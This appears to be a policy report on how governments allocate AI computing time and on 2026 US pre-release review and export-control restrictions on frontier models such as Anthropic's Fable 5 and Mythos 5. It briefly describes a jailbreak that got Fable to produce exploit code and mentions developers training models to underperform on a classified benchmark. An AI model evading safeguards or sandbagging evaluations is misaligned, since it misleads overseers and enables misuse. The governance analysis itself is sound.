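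The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for a 2024 call told reviewers to consider the project's fit with the call's theme, its readiness, the feasibility of its method, the team's experience, and the computing power it required. Scientific excellence was not a separate criterion. Leaving it out probably makes scoring easier, since reviewers can judge a team's readiness to use a machine more reliably than they can predict a discovery, but it also favours teams that have used such machines before.

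### One application to EuroHPC

Suppose a university team in Prague wants 60,000 node hours on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg, to train a language model on medical texts. A real team won that amount for six months, and one of its members, vantuan5644, estimates in *EuroHPC Compute Grant* that it would cost about $300,000 commercially.

The Prague team applies under AI for Science, which is open to university researchers, public bodies and companies taking part in EU-funded research. Other companies must use the industrial routes. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) set a deadline of 10:00 on 30 October 2026, and a team that missed it could still apply on 11 December.

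Technical reviewers, including staff of the computing centres, check whether the project is feasible on the machine. Other experts assess its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its work plan. Under the 2024 version of the call, they marked each of these three criteria from 0 to 5 (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total, so scoring 3 on all three was not enough.

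EuroHPC awards time in order of arrival to all proposals that reach the pass mark, regardless of how far above it they score. Under the 2024 rules, it stopped when the hours set aside for a given deadline ran out. A team that scored 10 and applied in September could get its hours while a team that scored 14 and applied on the last morning got none. The current call keeps the first-come rule.

EU-funded research projects take priority over both, and EuroHPC approves their applications without further evaluation. The projects avoid a second review of the same science, but the reviewers who approved the original grant may not have looked closely at how much computing time the project needed.

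If the Prague team succeeds, it gets access within a month of the deadline and has six months to use its hours. It must acknowledge EuroHPC in its publications, contribute to events that publicise the results and submit a final report.

A rejected applicant can apply again. EuroHPC advises applicants to take the committee's comments into account, so at least some applicants receive comments. PRACE, the European partnership that ran the reviews until the end of 2022, also gave applicants a right to reply to the assessment, according to its guide for applicants. A reply is an easy way to catch a reviewer's factual mistake, but it would be hard to fit into a one-month timetable.

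The team could probably also go to court. In case T-328/23, three members of a research consortium asked the EU General Court to annul EuroHPC's refusal of a grant. They sued under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows challenges to the decisions of EU bodies, and a refusal of computing time looks legally similar. But EuroHPC had refused that grant in August 2022 and the case dates from 2023, so a team that wanted six months on a supercomputer would do better to apply again at the next deadline.

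A committee of scientists and engineers ranks larger requests, such as those for Regular access, and recommends awards, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025). The Governing Board then formally approves the successful proposals. It does the same for Extreme Scale access, most recently in November 2026.

### Britain asks the applicants to review each other

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and another in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs AIRR with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

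The *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI to researchers and developers from universities, companies and the public sector. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, so six projects at the upper limit would have exceeded the total. Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August.

UKRI met this timetable by having applicants review each other's proposals, a method called distributed peer review, instead of recruiting a panel. It checks that applications are eligible, then sends each applicant up to five of the other proposals. Applicants have three to four weeks to give each proposal one to five stars, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the deadline.

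Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI divides applicants into pools with separate budgets and assigns reviews so that the scores an applicant gives cannot affect the ranking of their own proposal. It also rejects the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. These rules remove most of the incentive to cheat, but applicants may still lack the expertise to judge some of the proposals they review. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) warns reviewers that they may see proposals from other disciplines.

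After the reviews, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing hours first. If there are not enough hours for the whole top tier, or if some are left over for the middle tier, UKRI can choose among that tier's applications partly by lottery. The delivery team from UKRI and BIST makes the final decision.

Applicants receive their reviewers' comments unedited, and UKRI advises reviewers to write at least 250 words. UKRI also tells reviewers not to ask questions and to treat anything unclear as a weakness. If a reviewer misreads an application, the applicant therefore has no chance to respond before the decision, and neither the call nor the guidance describes an appeal process.

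UKRI reserves the right to change the assessment process, and it seems to have done so for an earlier call offering 2 million GPU hours. Startup Mag reported that two experts in AI and supercomputing would review each proposal. On 8 December 2025 UKRI updated the assessment section of its notice for the call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, to add the rules for distributed review. UKRI now tells anyone who does not want to take part in this trial not to apply.

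### Fast tracks and strategic reserves

Small requests usually skip expert review. EuroHPC's two quickest routes need only a technical check. In Britain, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of the delivery team can approve 20,000 GPU hours for a small or medium-sized business, which gets access within two weeks of applying.

This is sensible when the award is small. MeluXina's AI nodes have four GPUs each, so the $300,000 award works out at about $1.25 per GPU hour, and a Playground award of 5,000 hours would be worth a little over $6,000. An expert panel's time could easily cost more than that. The main risk is that a company wastes a few thousand hours, and even then it will usually have learned something about its software.

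Strategic reserves are harder to justify because they are much bigger. EuroHPC JU (2021) allowed its board to grant a small percentage of computing time without an open call in exceptional cases, such as strategic European initiatives and emergencies. The main beneficiary has been Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital replica of the planet.

EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) describes how Destination Earth obtained computing time as a strategic project. The project submitted its request on 1 October 2024. EuroHPC's Executive Director assessed whether the request was relevant, the Commission agreed that the project was strategic, and the Director then carried out a technical assessment. The board approved the request on 27 November. Destination Earth got 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five supercomputers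 for 2025 and 2026, half of what the rules allow for all strategic projects together. It could also use the other half until another strategic project needed it.

Such a reserve makes sense because multi-year projects can't be planned around a new competition every six months, and the response to an epidemic or a flood can't wait for the next application deadline. Governments should also decide whether Europe needs a digital replica of the Earth, rather than scientific reviewers, because that is a political choice for which governments should be accountable.

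Nobody compares the strategic project with the projects it displaces. Exceptions also tend to last. The board first chose Destination Earth in 2022 and, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, has now endorsed its access for 2027 and 2028. However, EuroHPC publishes the decision, caps the share and can reduce it if the project leaves its hours unused. UKRI and BIST have a looser power to pause any user's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The open access call sets no limit on these pauses and provides only for as much notice as possible.

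Some governments also use computing time to build up particular companies. In Britain, the government's Sovereign AI programme has offered up to 1 million GPU hours each to a small number of startups that it considers strategically significant. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the criteria, which include relevance to UK capability and a path to growth as well as technical quality. The programme also buys shares in startups, which gives it a financial reason to favour companies it already partly owns. This is a good argument for having someone else score the applications.

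In 2025 India's government chose Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, those chips would supply about 18 million GPU hours, more than twice the total available through Britain's open access call.

### How far reviewers agree

The argument against bypassing the experts depends on whether they can tell which proposals are best. Researchers have tested this ability by giving the same work to different reviewers, but they have mostly used grant proposals and conference papers, not requests for computing time.

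In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, re-examined the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not predict how often other researchers later cited them.

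Elizabeth Pier and colleagues got a bleaker result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about which were better. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so the study shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals but doesn't test whether they can recognise bad ones.

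A larger Australian study suggests that changing a few panel members can often change which proposals win. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, used the panel scores of 2,705 medical research proposals to simulate the results with slightly different panels. About 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and the other 29% won or lost depending on who scored them.

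Reviewers of applications for computing time may do somewhat better than this, since part of their job is to check whether software runs efficiently on many processors, which test results can settle. They have no such tests for excellence or impact. Under EuroHPC's 2024 rules, a single mark of 3 instead of 4 on either criterion could turn a pass into a failure.

### Lotteries, prices and quotas

If reviewers can pick out the best and worst proposals but not rank the ones in between, a lottery for the middle group loses little accuracy. It also saves panels the time spent arguing over tiny differences in score, and it gives no advantage to famous universities. Britain's three tiers follow this logic fairly closely.

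A lottery would also improve on EuroHPC's queue. Neither selects among adequate proposals on merit, but the queue favors teams with staff ready to write an application early, while a lottery would treat all teams equally. The queue's advantage is that a team can improve its chances by applying sooner.

Lotteries work less well when requests differ greatly in size. One request for 1.4 million hours would take 17.5% of Britain's whole budget of hours, and a larger share of the budget for its own pool. If it won the draw, many smaller projects might lose at once. UKRI could reduce this problem by holding separate draws for large and small requests. Losing applicants also learn little from a lottery, except that they were good enough to enter.

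Charging for computing time makes applicants reveal how much they want it, and even a low price gives them a reason not to request more than they need. Under IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, private cloud companies supply the processors, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for startups, researchers, students and public bodies, who pay the rest. In 2025 the government reported more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

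The drawback is that what applicants will pay also depends on their wealth. A student with a good idea may be unable to pay 65 rupees an hour for thousands of hours, while a well-funded startup could easily afford it. Britain applies a milder version to companies but exempts universities. Under its subsidy rules, the free computing time may make up at most 70% of a small company's costs for a feasibility study, and 45% for developing a product. The company has to cover the rest, so it is less likely to propose something it doesn't believe in.

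Quotas spare reviewers comparisons they cannot sensibly make, such as between a physics simulation and a startup's translation software. EuroHPC lets AI for industry use up to 30% of its computing time and AI for science up to 25%. These ceilings protect traditional scientific computing from the demand for AI, but they don't guarantee either AI group any hours. The Czech national scheme sets aside up to 10% of its resources for the smallest projects, which get a technical check but no score, according to IT4Innovations' *Open access evaluation*.

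A quota is easier to defend than a reserve that ministers fill with projects they have already picked, because officials have to choose the quota's percentages openly and before they know which applicants will benefit. A quota can still waste computing hours if too few good projects apply in its category, and the percentages are bound to be somewhat arbitrary.

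## Review of models before release in the United States

The US government began deciding who could use a powerful new AI model before it had a procedure for doing so. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. Later that month, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more.

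White House officials told Anthropic they opposed its plan to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. They were worried about security, and some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's use of Mythos. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that an administration official then confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg.

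Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The security worry had better support. Lowenkron and Anderson report that members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, and every new organisation with access would be another possible source of leaks. But those organisations would also have used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so keeping them out also carried a security risk.

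No law obviously gave the White House a veto. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that it had legal authority over the matter, but thought Anthropic was wise not to risk going ahead anyway. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and was trying to repair its relations with the rest of the government. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy commentator whom Zvi cites, thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies.

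### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models that companies choose to submit. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered it unreleased models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in the spring of 2026.

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give the government access to major models both before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public reporting. Zvi adds that CAISI's tests had not noticeably slowed releases and had carried no consequences, so a developer could release a model right after receiving a worrying result.

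Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Kevin Frazier wanted to build on this arrangement. They suggested that companies give CAISI access to any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and prepare for them. The James Madison Institute liked the idea partly because it would require no new law. The White House had just wanted to keep Mythos from particular users, but the proposal would not have given officials that power. In June the President gave the leading role to an intelligence agency rather than CAISI.

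### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a review process: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials.

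Under section 3(a), the departments must develop a classified set of tests to measure a model's skill at cyber operations. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The officials consulted have no vote, so responsibility is clearer here than under the rules for the export-control committees.

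The order is less clear about whether the Director determines the threshold itself or the designation of each model. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary in Mondaq, interprets it as giving the Director the final word on which models meet the threshold. The departments share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

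Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

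An earlier plan for the order would have allowed the government 90 days of access, according to Mondaq. The order allows 30 days, but that period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before everyone else. A developer could therefore meet every deadline and still wait months to sell its product. The order also has no rule for settling disagreements between the developer and the government about a partner.

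Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, since it invokes no statute that would support one. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, so agencies can still use their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

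Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model is still under review on day 45 cannot sue under the order, and neither can a hospital that wanted to be a trusted partner. Either could still sue under the Constitution or a statute. But if the developer agreed to the government's request, a court might not treat that request as a final decision it can review.

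The order sets out how the NSA Director should label a model as dangerous, but its largest gap is that it gives nobody the power to then require safeguards, delay the release or refuse it. This is consistent with a voluntary scheme, but it means that officials who want a delay have to use persuasion or find a different law.

Early commentators assumed that the review would be voluntary in practice. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach". Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the review as "entirely optional" in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 8 June, and said companies could ignore the administration whenever the process became inconvenient. OpenAI's next release made it seem much less likely that companies could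 do so.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, about five weeks before the framework was due. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at an internal meeting that the government had asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, quotes a memo in which Altman said the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Altman hoped to release the model more broadly a couple of weeks later.

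OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June. Its public notice, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording implied less government control than the memo did, since officials can be given a list of names without being asked to approve each one. Both accounts could still be accurate if officials could object to names on the list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published four days after the announcement, says the federal government vetted the partners.

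In a public post, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The restriction had lasted about twelve days.

The Decoder's account names three offices that dealt with OpenAI, and they were not the ones that section 3 puts in charge.

| Office | Role under section 3 | Reported part in the GPT-5.6 release |
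| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA (Defense Department) | Helps lead; its Director makes the designation | None |
| Treasury | Helps lead | None |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps lead; consulted on the designation | None |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Consulted | Held talks that led to the limited release |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Consulted, through the President's science adviser | Held talks that led to the limited release |
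| Commerce Department | Consulted, through its standards institute | The Secretary warned OpenAI to get more agencies' approval |

The lead departments may well have taken part privately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly played a leading role in drafting the order, so the Treasury probably had a view on the first big release after it. But OpenAI had to deal with whichever officials contacted it.

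Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's call is the best evidence about whether any single office could approve a release. OpenAI had already shared its plans for the limited release with senior officials when Lutnick warned Altman against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Apparently, even the limited release needed more than the agreement of the officials who had asked for it. Reports of the July approval attributed it to "the Trump administration" without identifying who gave it.

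An exporter of AI chips knows which departments may object and that a missed deadline counts as no objection. OpenAI, by contrast, could face a new objection from any senior official, and silence from the others had no defined meaning. Officials had just made Anthropic withdraw its model Fable, although, according to The Information, they had raised no objection when the company told them of its plans to release it.

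Members of Congress also had trouble identifying the decision-maker. In August, five Democratic senators sent six officials questions about the government's handling of new models. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) is addressed to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the White House Chief of Staff, the National Cyber Director and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It is not addressed to the Director of the NSA, who makes the only decision that section 3 assigns to an individual.

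### The framework finished in August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and companies without an invitation had to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

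Most public information comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers a frontier model only if it is closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

This test seems to differ from the order's, which covers only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models. "National-security risk" could also include help with biological weapons, or almost any other concern officials have. A developer that knows its model is weak at hacking therefore can't be sure that the model falls outside the framework.

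The exclusion of open models is harder to explain on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. If the government could check only one kind of model before release, open models would be the better choice. Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The practical defence is that Alibaba and DeepSeek would not submit their models to the NSA anyway, and that reviewing only American open models would hold back the Chinese companies' American competitors.

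During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals did not address. The restriction would also burden a company that uses its newest model to write its code.

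Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. That makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave differently from the product. But it leaves the developer little time to fix a problem, and any delay holds up a finished product. A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will carry out the review, so the framework seems to keep the arrangement that made GPT-5.6's release confusing.

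More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to release the White House framework for testing AI models, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts but insisted that the review process be public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

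Little more about the framework has become public since. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 6 October two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on it. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

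### Choosing the trusted partners

The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the 30-day review, because it determines who can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The order gives some idea of who should benefit, since Section 2 directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

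In practice, officials have chosen partners without published criteria. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government also let some US companies have Mythos on the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had approved access by early August. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers and smaller firms to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate.

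Britain's public computing scheme handles a similar scarcity better, because UKRI publishes its criteria and sends every losing applicant the reviewers' comments. An American hospital that did not get early access to Mythos has no application to resubmit, and it may not know that anybody considered it. There is a good reason to keep the list of partners secret, because criminals could use it to learn where to look for a copy of the model. That reason does not apply to the criteria. A rule that partners must run critical infrastructure, employ people who can fix the flaws they find and meet a set security standard would reveal nothing about the model.

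Access for foreign users is even more sensitive. Zvi writes that in the spring the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European firms access to Mythos, and that Anthropic wanted to agree but the White House was refusing to allow it. He wondered whether the motive was security or irritation with the Europeans. Outsiders cannot tell without a stated reason, and the refusal leaves European banks with unpatched software whatever the motive.

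Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points to a domestic version of the problem: under the present arrangement, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would forbid this, though Conner's example is hypothetical and nothing suggests that it has happened.

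### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues that the administration has built what amounts to a licensing system without authority from Congress. Officials, Conner says, now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Ball reached a similar conclusion from the right in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Ball had argued when Trump signed the order that it in effect created a mandatory preapproval system, and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

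Conner says the administration sets the standards, while Ball says nobody, including the administration, knows what they are. Ball's description better fits what happened in June. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the deadline for a benchmark and a threshold was still weeks away, and OpenAI's public notice didn't mention any test that the model had failed or needed to pass. The August framework may have supplied some standards, but its main terms reportedly aren't clearly defined.

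GPT-5.6 did not legally need a licence, because OpenAI would have broken no known law by launching it openly on 26 June. The critics' argument is still persuasive because the Commerce Department had made another company withdraw its models two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI reason to think that an open launch could become unlawful soon afterwards. Mondaq had already predicted that participation would be close to "de facto mandatory", because a company that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

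As evidence that companies take part freely, the administration can point to the text of the order, the companies' agreement in August and the short delay. A White House spokesperson told The Information that the White House was collaborating with AI companies on shared approaches. Companies do have their own reasons to take part, since they sell to the government and would suffer if their model caused a disaster. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company agreed freely or under pressure. The only convincing evidence would be a case in which a company declined a request and suffered nothing for it, and no such case is publicly known.

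Even Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Zvi thinks a formal review limited to the largest models could be good, perhaps even necessary, but expected this one to be badly made. They object mainly to how the government uses the power. De Mooy proposes that a model be released when the time for its review runs out, unless officials invoke a specific law and give their reasons in writing. The proposal also allows an appeal to a different authority. These changes would address most of what went wrong with GPT-5.6 without requiring officials to reveal how they test a model.

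The five senators wanted Congress to legislate because, according to MeriTalk, they believed a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called the government's responses to the Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard. Representative Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would replace the existing framework, wants a civilian agency to review models.

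Smaller developers worry that customers will come to prefer models that seem to have government approval, which only the big closed developers can get. Companies that release open weights don't know whether they may submit a model voluntarily. Nolan points out that a company outside the framework also avoids the 30-day wait and could use the time to catch up, so the harm is uncertain. But a small company can't plan for either outcome without reading the rules.

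The administration has said little publicly to defend the secrecy, and the White House declined to comment to Axios. The order classifies the benchmark, which implies a security reason. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A foreign government could also learn which abilities American officials consider most dangerous and which they cannot yet detect.

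None of this is a reason to keep the deadlines, the names of the responsible offices or the route for complaints secret. As De Mooy argues, export controls are a useful comparison, because the government publishes the performance limits for chips but keeps some of its assessment methods classified. The White House also explained its framework to the large developers, which have the most to gain from gaming it, but withheld it from small developers, the public and apparently much of Congress.

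AI companies have kept releasing stronger models since August, but these releases do little to settle the argument because the government does not routinely publish which models it reviewed, how long it took or what it asked for. If a model comes out on schedule, officials may have had no objection, the developer may have quietly changed something, or the developer may not have submitted the model at all. The accord that the largest companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

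CAISI's public reports might have filled part of this gap. But within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing them, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that it was still not publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

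## Orders that stop one company's model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, its way of notifying a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The department had sent such letters to chip companies for years. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

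### How the letter works

An exporter normally uses the control list and what it knows about the buyer to work out for itself whether it needs a licence. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement directly, and it can cover goods that are not on the list.

The letter to Anthropic cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. The agency can announce the requirement publicly or notify a single company.

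The section doesn't name the official who must sign. BIS's parallel rule for connected vehicles, eCFR's *“Is-informed” notices*, gives that power only to the bureau's Under Secretary and officials the Under Secretary designates. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Under Secretary's superior, sent the letter to Anthropic.

The notice must tell the company which exports need a licence because of the risk. The section does not require BIS to show its evidence, set an end date or hear from the company first. The licence requirement applies immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a federal rule.

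A company that objects can apply for the licence, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. This requirement suits a firm selling radios to a named buyer in Russia, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no particular buyer to describe.

The company can probably also appeal to the Under Secretary, though in this case he would have been reviewing a letter from his superior. A lawsuit would be difficult because the export statute exempts actions taken under it from most judicial review. Negotiating is usually the best option.

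BIS letters to companies typically concerned specific buyers and often preceded a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022, before its October rule restricting sales to China (Export Compliance Daily, 2023), and sent others to Nvidia as recently as 2025 (Mondaq, 2026).

A chip company that gets such a letter stops some shipments and may lose a market, but its other customers keep the chips they already have. A model that runs on the developer's servers, by contrast, can become unavailable to all its users at once.

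### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried in the Miami Herald.

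Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's two public statements mention no such request. The Miami Herald's account suggests that officials first contacted the company about the problem on the Friday. If so, the request, the refusal and the letter all came within a day.

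Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required a licence for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Spencer Fane. That would have put the deadline at about 6:50 pm. Anthropic described the order as taking effect immediately and mentioned no grace period. The company disabled both models late that evening and left its older ones available. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 am.

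The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a nationality check would not have shown who was covered, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Business customers also made compliance harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's internal software might automatically pass requests from foreign employees or contractors to the model.

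Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew the order would do so. An official's remark to Axios that the model needed to remain "locked down" supports this but doesn't prove it. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. American users might therefore keep access under a future order, but only if they first prove their status.

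### Eighteen days of negotiation

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday. On Friday, President Trump told Axios that he did not see the company as a national-security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The order stayed in force for another eleven days.

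Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile in the talks to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His new letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

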